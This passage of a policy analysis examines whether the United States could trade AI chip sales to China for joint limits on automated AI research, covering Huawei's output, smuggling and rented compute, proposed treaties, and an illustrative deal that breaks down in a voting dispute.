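The stockpile should run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, still far fewer than Nvidia should produce in 2028.

Washington could instead ease its controls on memory. In one of the report's hypothetical cases, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it, and its output rises from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 11 million. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion, but Washington could make such sales legal. Beijing might prefer buying memory to buying finished Nvidia chips, because memory would give Chinese chipmakers more business instead of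 taking it away. For the same reason, allowing memory sales would be a larger concession for the United States.

Forecasts of Huawei's output have been badly wrong before. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, US government officials in July 2025 expected Huawei to be able to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while others projected 700,000 or more. The later estimate of 800,000 supports the higher projection. Much of the disagreement came from processors that Huawei had secretly obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through two little-known companies. An American negotiator who relied on the 200,000 figure would have overestimated how much China needed imports.

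Comparing processing speed alone also overstates Huawei's capacity in one way and understates it in another. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips achieve less of their rated speed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on them and failed, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. But Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which matters most for running finished models. If it used only Chinese HBM, it would ship 3.2% as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2028, compared with 1% as much processing power. Its chips are therefore more useful for running automated researchers than for training the models behind them.

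### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways, from diversions out of the legal supply chain and from sales to Chinese buyers. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted by the end of 2025. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gives a central estimate of 530,000. The second method, which multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales, gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

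The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

Later evidence points towards the upper part of the range. Writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. On the rough assumption that each H100-equivalent needs about a kilowatt, that is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. They also note that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records sending there. Some of that gap does not reflect smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. Many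 of the servers also contain no AI chips. Juniewicz reports a similar mismatch in a narrower comparison, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

Rented compute is even harder to count, because cloud companies do not publish what their Chinese customers use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that, after accounting for American AI developers' share, Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents held by cloud providers headquartered in the US. At the top of that range, China would be renting several times as much compute as it has at home.

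How much compute Chinese companies rent is uncertain, and this affects what Washington has to offer. The remote access rule of November 2026 could cut off much of that compute. If Chinese companies were renting about a million equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimates, licences to keep renting would give them more compute than most of the chip sales under discussion.

### How far Chinese models trail

Most comparisons of model quality are between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these comparisons are a reasonable guide to China's position, though they leave out any better Chinese model that its developer has kept closed.

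Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far behind an open-weight model is by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because nobody had released a better open-weight model in the meantime. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the day it is measured.

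Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds gaps of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

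These figures cover only released models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A laboratory would use its best internal model for automated research, so the gap that matters for a trigger could be longer than any of these.

### One sale, worked through

Traders have moved about 600,000 H200s to Hong Kong, where they were being held until Beijing allowed them into the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). A deal might release them.

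Each H200 is one H100-equivalent, so China's compute would rise 21%, from 2.8 million to 3.4 million H100-equivalents. The new chips would make up 18% of the total. The increase would be 33% if China started with 1.8 million and 12.5% if it started with 4.8 million. The next table applies the same calculation to larger sales. In the table, the 880,000 chips are those the Commerce Department had licensed by May 2026, and the 3.4 million are those Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell.

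| Chips sold | H100-equivalents added | Increase in China's compute | Share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 H200s | 0.6 million | 21% | 18% |
| 880,000 licensed chips, counted as H200s | 0.88 million | 31% | 24% |
| 600,000 B200s | 1.36 million | 49% | 33% |
| 3.4 million chips, counted as H200s | 3.4 million | 121% | 55% |

The licensed chips would provide as much compute as Huawei's entire output for 2026. The largest sale would more than double what China has.

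These estimates assume that the new chips would not replace other compute. Chinese companies would probably smuggle and rent less, and buy less from Huawei, so the net gain would be smaller. The 600,000 H200s would also do little for automated research if they were spread across dozens of cloud companies. If one developer had them all, it would have nearly as much compute as Elon Musk's xAI had at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 660,000 equivalents.

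A single sale also loses importance quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The 600,000 chips equal 3% of the 20 million equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and would equal less than 1% of the total a year later at that growth rate.

The growth rate can also be used to convert chips into time. If China's compute would otherwise double every year, a sale of the size now waiting in Hong Kong would add 21% and put it 3.3 months ahead of schedule. If China's compute would grow as fast as the world's, the gain would be just under two months. Unrestricted sales of the same chip, at 3.4 million chips, could bring China's compute forward by about 14 months if it would otherwise double every year, or 8 months at the world's growth rate.

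#### What the permission is worth

Washington would concede only permission to buy the chips, and China would still pay for them. At the reported price of $27,000 each for Chinese buyers, 600,000 H200s would cost $16.2 billion. The black market gives a rough idea of what the permission is worth. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so some buyers will pay an extra 50% to 100% to get around the controls. At that premium, permission to buy all 600,000 chips would be worth $8 billion to $16 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because legal sales on this scale would lower the premium and Beijing has been turning the H200 away.

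Money may limit Chinese developers as well. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If they could not afford many more chips, easing the controls would help them less.

The harm to the United States depends on whether the chips would otherwise go to American customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP) saw only weak public evidence that selling existing stocks of H200s at current prices would take supply from American buyers, since they were buying few chips of that generation. But making new chips would use memory and factory capacity that could have gone into better chips for American companies.

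The main downside of easing the controls is a smaller US lead in compute. The United States has about seven times as much compute on its territory as China. The 600,000 H200s would add about a third to the 1.8 million H200 equivalents inside China and cut that ratio to roughly 5.4 to 1. The 3.4 million chips would cut it to about 2.5 to 1.

### Does compute hold back automated research?

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas by training models and measuring the results. Since 2025, economists and AI researchers have disagreed about whether those experiments would determine how fast research advances.

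Those who expect chips to be a bottleneck argue that many ideas work on small models but fail on large ones, so a laboratory has to test them at close to full scale, and even a brilliant researcher has to wait for chips. Others argue that better researchers would choose experiments more carefully, learn more from small ones and catch mistakes before wasting a run. They argue that these researchers would also make training more efficient, so the same chips could run more experiments.

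Economists describe the disagreement with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let *L* be research labour and *C* the compute for experiments, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, research output is

*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Suppose that automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 while compute for experiments stays the same. If σ is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of additional labour would make it fully double. If σ is 2, output rises about 266-fold. Then doubling the compute for experiments would double output again if σ is 0.5, but add less than 3% if σ is 2.

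#### Evidence from company records

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, compute and labour were substitutes, so more researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In a second model, which included the growing size of the most advanced systems and therefore the need for more compute in each full-scale experiment, compute and labour were complements, so a shortage of either would limit the usefulness of the other.

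The two results come from the same data but rest on different assumptions about how large an experiment must be to be informative. The sample is also small, covering four companies over eleven years, and it ends before AI systems were doing much of the research.

#### Evidence from 2026

METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, which gives some support to those who doubt that compute is a bottleneck. But Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their compute faster than the world as a whole, and that slower expansion could slow the growth in their models' capabilities. Neither side has yet identified a laboratory whose research sped up while its chips stayed the same, which would be the most direct test.

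China's position is the closest thing to a natural experiment. If models improved only as fast as compute, a country with a seventh of America's compute would be about 20 months behind, because the world's stock of compute takes that long to grow sevenfold. The measured gaps between Chinese and American models range from three to ten months. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that he is surprised that differences in compute have not given closed models a growing lead.

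The comparison has weaknesses, all of which may make compute look like less of a bottleneck than it is. A country that follows can learn from the leader's published methods and the behaviour of its models, and so avoid many of the leader's failed experiments. That helps it to catch up but would not help it to automate research first. Much American compute also serves customers or belongs to companies that don't build frontier models, so the compute gap between the leading laboratories may be smaller than the gap between the countries. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable the followers' models are. China's small lag is therefore good evidence that a trailing country can stay close with few chips, but much weaker evidence that it could overtake the leader with them.

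### What each answer does to the bargain

More chips help whichever side of the dispute is right, since automated researchers run on chips too. But which side is right determines whether a country without the extra chips can make up for them with better software.

If China has no other way to get this computing power, easing the controls is a valuable concession, and the United States would be giving up a real part of its lead. The chips would also bring China to the trigger sooner, which in the scoring example from bargaining theory was enough to make the trailing state refuse the package. The estimates suggest that reaching the trigger two or three months early with 600,000 H200s would barely change China's calculation, but reaching it a year early with 3.4 million might.

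If compute is the bottleneck in AI research, limits on that research would also be easier to enforce. Inspectors could monitor large chip clusters, which are much easier to find than ideas, and capping the compute used for experiments would slow research directly.

If software can make up for a shortage of chips, the United States gives up less by selling them but also gets less in return. In the scoring example, the trigger lowered the trailing state's score by 3, so that state would refuse a package in which the chips were worth only 2. The American lead in compute would also offer less protection, because China could reach full automation with the chips it already has, and Washington would therefore have more reason to want binding limits.

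Nobody can settle the question yet, so each government will bargain on its own guess. A trade is easiest if China values chips more than the United States does. Their behaviour in 2026 suggests that the United States values them more, since it tightened its controls as though compute decided the race, while China left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong.

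## Proposals for trading chips for AI limits, and the objections

Few writers on a US–Chinese AI agreement propose offering China chips in return. Some would keep the export controls and discuss safety separately, while others would relax the controls whatever China does. Their reasons give some idea of what advisers in Washington and Beijing might accept, though most of the writers are American and some work for a company with money at stake.

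### Safety talks without chips

Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued before the Beijing summit of May 2026 that Washington should reject any chips-for-safety deal. He thinks a grand bargain to end the AI rivalry is neither realistic nor desirable. He would prefer narrow talks on extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. The two countries could compare how they organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix weaknesses before release. They would not share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, or the prompts that make models reveal sensitive data.

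Singer thinks these talks could work now because Chinese researchers have begun to study the same dangers. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. If both governments want to manage a risk, neither has to offer the other a concession to discuss it. That argument works for testing methods, which either side can share without giving up much, but not for a tight trigger.

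Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, takes a similar position after meeting Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he reports that they all complained about American restrictions in the same order: export controls, limits on remote access to compute, then company blacklists. They asked to talk about managing risk only after raising these complaints.

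Beall concludes that the controls give the United States leverage. He proposes a "competition floor", above which the United States would keep tightening export controls and below which the two countries would coordinate on weaponised and runaway AI. But threatening to restrict chips wins concessions only if the other side can avoid the restriction by cooperating, and under Beall's plan the controls would tighten whether or not it cooperated.

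Beall's Chinese contacts may also distrust the arms control model. When he mentioned that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, one contact replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Relaxing the controls anyway

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argued for looser export controls in a Brookings article in the summer of 2026. MacCarthy restates their case in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026). Chinese authorities don't want their AI industry to depend on American chips, because the United States could exploit that dependence at any time. They would rather accept that Huawei's chips will be worse for training models for some time than depend on American chips permanently. On this view, the controls mainly help Beijing move Chinese companies to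 domestic suppliers.

If MacCarthy is right, the United States would lose little by relaxing the controls, but it could not expect much in return either.

MacCarthy expected safety talks to continue without a trade. He cited a recent report on frontier AI from a committee affiliated with China's internet regulator, which described the risks in much the same terms as Western researchers. He thought China was ready to discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons and keeping AI systems under human control.

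### Amodei's slowdown and Beijing's reply

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributes the recent acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, the process a trigger would limit. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

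Amodei would not trade chips for China's cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. His plan for a slowdown depends on the American lead, because American companies can take more time over safety only if Chinese companies cannot overtake them meanwhile.

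Anthropic had made related arguments before. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has also published two scenarios for 2028. In one, looser access to compute leaves China competitive near the frontier. In the other, tighter controls help democracies avoid a close race. By this reasoning, selling chips to get a safety agreement would use up the lead that gives American developers time to be careful.

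China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admits a slowdown will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models first. Amodei's plan would indeed leave negotiations with China until last, after the restrictions had weakened its position. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so it would gain commercially from the controls it recommends.

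Other Chinese comments were more open to talks. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, as saying the next day that there was a "growing need" for cooperation on AI. In the same report, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the two presidents could create political space just by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries.

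Amodei has not moved towards a trade since then. In his second essay, published on 30 November, he asks Congress to pass three chip bills, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. One, the MATCH Act, would press American allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

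He may not expect anyone to meet that condition. An earlier essay, quoted in *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that authoritarian states would keep developing AI if democracies stopped, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a halt.

#### Threaten first, or stop first

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) come closest to proposing a chips-for-safety deal. They argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that slows both countries. The threat can work only if Washington is prepared to stop throttling once China agrees.

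A trigger that froze both countries at once would fix China in second place unless China also received enough compute to narrow the gap. Giving China that compute would conflict with Amodei's plan, which relies on the gap to give American companies time.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, doubts that the American lead can provide enough time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If China still insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

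A pause would be more credible to China than a speech because the United States would have to give something up. But it would also leave American negotiators with less to offer, and China could use the pause to catch up and then demand chips as well.

### A draft treaty

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, is an earlier proposal that combined access to AI with limits on it. It took its name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Under the proposal, the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. But this coalition would still have to decide what terms to offer China.

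The most detailed later proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty that would stop general AI systems from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that systems much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. The United States and China would jointly lead the agreement as the first members of an executive council, and could later admit other countries.

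#### Limits on training and chips

The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit.

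Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At half their rated 8-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. A hidden group of that size could reach the lower threshold in about a week, but would take two years to reach the upper one.

Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to tell whether a company was training a new model or running an existing one.

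These limits would make the chips less valuable to China. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, working together at half speed, could pass 10²⁴ operations in about half an hour. China could therefore use almost none of that capacity to train frontier models, though it could use the chips to run existing ones. The United States would also risk less by selling the chips, as long as the treaty held. If China left the treaty, it would still have the chips and could use them without limits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a country that already has chips tries to build superintelligence before others can stop it.

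#### Limits on research

Limits on training would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations in three years' time would achieve what takes 27 times as many today. A single discovery can match years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about 7.2.

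The draft therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would rely on whistleblowers and their own intelligence services. This may be practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But automation would make monitoring harder, because a laboratory whose AI systems did the research would have fewer people to interview.

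Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI systems can automate AI research. They argue that once such systems exist, governments would have to control how companies run models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive inspection. By that standard, a trigger based on measured automation would come too late. About a year after Scher and colleagues published their draft, Anthropic declared that its own automation threshold had been met.

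#### What members would get

Members would keep their current AI systems and gain some assurance that rivals were not secretly building better ones. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions where stronger pressure was needed. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

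China's main gain would be political. It would share control of the treaty with the United States, and the American lead would stop growing. The draft does not guarantee China any particular number of chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead, which they justify by the danger of extinction. They judged that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to sign. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the limits in stages.

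### Limits that are easier to check

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests the cruder approach of limiting how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. It argues that even this would cause a significant delay, because AI systems need large additions of capacity to improve themselves. Satellites and electricity records could reveal most large sites, so inspectors would not have to judge how fast research was moving.

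A cap on new capacity would leave most of the American lead in place, so China would probably ask for a larger allowance. The cap would also make the best chips more valuable, because each country would want as much computing as possible from every watt. At roughly a kilowatt each, 600,000 H200s would use 0.6 gigawatts of China's allowance. Newer chips that did twice as much computing per watt would need half that power to do the same amount of computing.

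Amodei has instead proposed a law that would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait as an experiment.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Fourteen-day waits would then add only 84 days, while the legal version would add 12 to 18 months. The advantage for a treaty is that the wait begins when a company finishes training a model, so nobody has to measure how much AI has accelerated research. Inspectors would still need the company's logs to check that the model was not doing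 research during the wait.

### Terms that might make a deal last

Whatever limit the two governments chose, China could receive chips before it had to restrain its research. Negotiators can reduce this commitment problem in several ways, but they can't remove it.

#### Renting compute

If Chinese developers rented chips instead of buying them, Washington could punish a breach by cutting off their access, and the remote access rule has created the licences this would need. But the developers would have to put their models and research code in data centres that depended on American permission, and they might fear both spying and a sudden cut-off.

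Renting has many opponents in Washington. Chris McGuire, who helped tighten the controls under Biden, wants to stop Chinese companies from renting any chip they are not allowed to buy. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department more power to do this. Beijing might object too, since MacCarthy says it is trying to end its dependence on American technology. But remote access came second among the complaints Beall heard, so some influential people in China evidently want it.

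#### Releasing licences in stages

The United States could approve chips in batches, each after China had completed an agreed step. The schedule would be hard to choose because nobody knows how soon automation will reach the trigger. If AI is progressing at twice its old rate, a year of quarterly batches would cover what used to be two years of progress. China might receive the last batch before the trigger took effect, or the trigger might stop China before it received most of the chips.

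Congress could also interrupt the schedule. Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, has urged Congress to push for a complete ban on selling advanced chips there, and the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the most valuable ones for at least 18 months.

#### Checking where chips are

A location check can work by timing a chip's reply to a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. Such checks would help keep rented chips in the agreed data centres and make it harder to divert chips sold to other countries.

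Scher and colleagues doubt that remote methods are ready, because owners might defeat them by refusing to update a chip's software. They would rely on physical access first. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20 and would probably object to a chip that reported its location to a foreign government.

#### Snapback for both sides

The United States can already restore its controls by changing a licence rule, so a snapback clause would matter mainly to China. If the United States cut off chip supplies, China could resume automated research, but that would bring back the danger the deal was meant to reduce. China could instead suspend export licences for gallium or germanium, which would hurt the United States without making AI more dangerous. American manufacturers would oppose a treaty that put their supplies at risk over a dispute about AI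 research, and China's foreign ministry already describes American chip restrictions as economic coercion.

#### Easing controls only after inspection

Washington could make each export licence depend on what inspectors found instead of on a Chinese promise. It would then rely less on trust, provided the inspectors could tell whether China was keeping to the limits. They might be able to confirm how many chips a data centre had, but struggle to tell automated AI research from ordinary software work.

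*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that people may be unable to understand a system that continually rewrites its own algorithms. It also quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped.

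Amodei's embedded evaluators have the necessary access, but Anthropic chose them and can redact what they publish. Two governments would need evaluators whom neither could control.

The Institute for Progress recommends that, before any deal, the US–China dialogue develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare verification measures. The proposal follows a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

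### An illustrative deal

The following terms combine several of these ideas. They are an invented example, and no government has proposed them.

1. **Safety contacts.** Both governments keep their channel for AI incidents and share testing methods, even if the other clauses fail.
2. **Compute.** The United States lets Chinese companies rent 600,000 H100-equivalents in named data centres in Singapore and Malaysia. It releases 150,000 each quarter for a year, then keeps all of them available on contracts that always have at least four quarters to run.
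3. **Trigger.** Limits begin in both countries when any developer in either one improves its models at three times the rate it could achieve without AI assistance. Automation must be a substantial cause.
4. **Limits.** Developers wait 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. They also stop increasing the compute they spend on automated research.
5. **Inspection.** Evaluators from other countries work inside the leading laboratories. They give a joint panel their measurements but not the companies' methods.
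6. **Decision.** The panel has two American members, two Chinese members and one from a neutral country. Each quarter it votes on whether a developer has reached the trigger and whether anyone has broken the limits. Either finding requires four votes.
7. **Penalties.** After a finding of breach by China, the United States withdraws a quarter of the rented compute for each month the breach continues. If the United States breaks the limits or withholds compute without a finding, China may suspend its gallium and germanium licences.

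The first clause protects cooperation that both governments already want. The trigger is set at three because Anthropic has already declared that a threshold of two has been met, so a treaty with that lower trigger might begin with its limits in force.

China might consider the compute a poor offer. Its companies may have been renting about a million H100-equivalents before the November rule, so Beijing might see the deal as Washington returning part of what it had just taken away.

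#### Where a dispute would stop it

Suppose that after a year, evaluators at an American laboratory estimate that it is improving its models 2.9 times as fast as it would without AI assistance, with a plausible range of 2.2 to 4.3. The American members of the panel vote that the laboratory has reached the trigger for the limits, because the limits would preserve their country's lead. The Chinese members vote against and accuse the laboratory of exaggerating its progress to keep China in second place. To convince them, the laboratory would have to reveal the evidence it most wants to keep secret.

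The neutral member agrees with the Americans, but that makes only three votes, so the limits do not begin and China keeps its rented compute. Washington must then either keep providing the compute although the limits have not begun, or withhold it without a finding, which allows China to suspend mineral exports. The deal would probably collapse at this point even if both governments had followed every clause.

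If a Chinese laboratory improved quickly, China could say that the rented chips explained the acceleration and that automation was not a substantial cause. Even METR could give only a tentative estimate of how much AI assistance had contributed at Anthropic.

Changing the voting rule would not solve the problem. If three votes were enough, one neutral person could stop the most valuable research in both countries, and the governments would fight over who that person should be. If the limits began unless four members voted against them, either country could impose them by making an accusation. The limits would also bind the accuser, but the leading country might accept that to preserve its lead.

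Delays in assessment would also matter. METR took eleven weeks to assess one cooperating company. In that time, a laboratory working at three times its former pace would make as much progress as it used to make in 33 weeks.

The governments could avoid the vote on acceleration by making the 90-day wait apply to every new frontier model from the day they signed. They would then argue only about which models counted as frontier and when training had ended. But this would be the strictest trigger, and China would want more compute in return.
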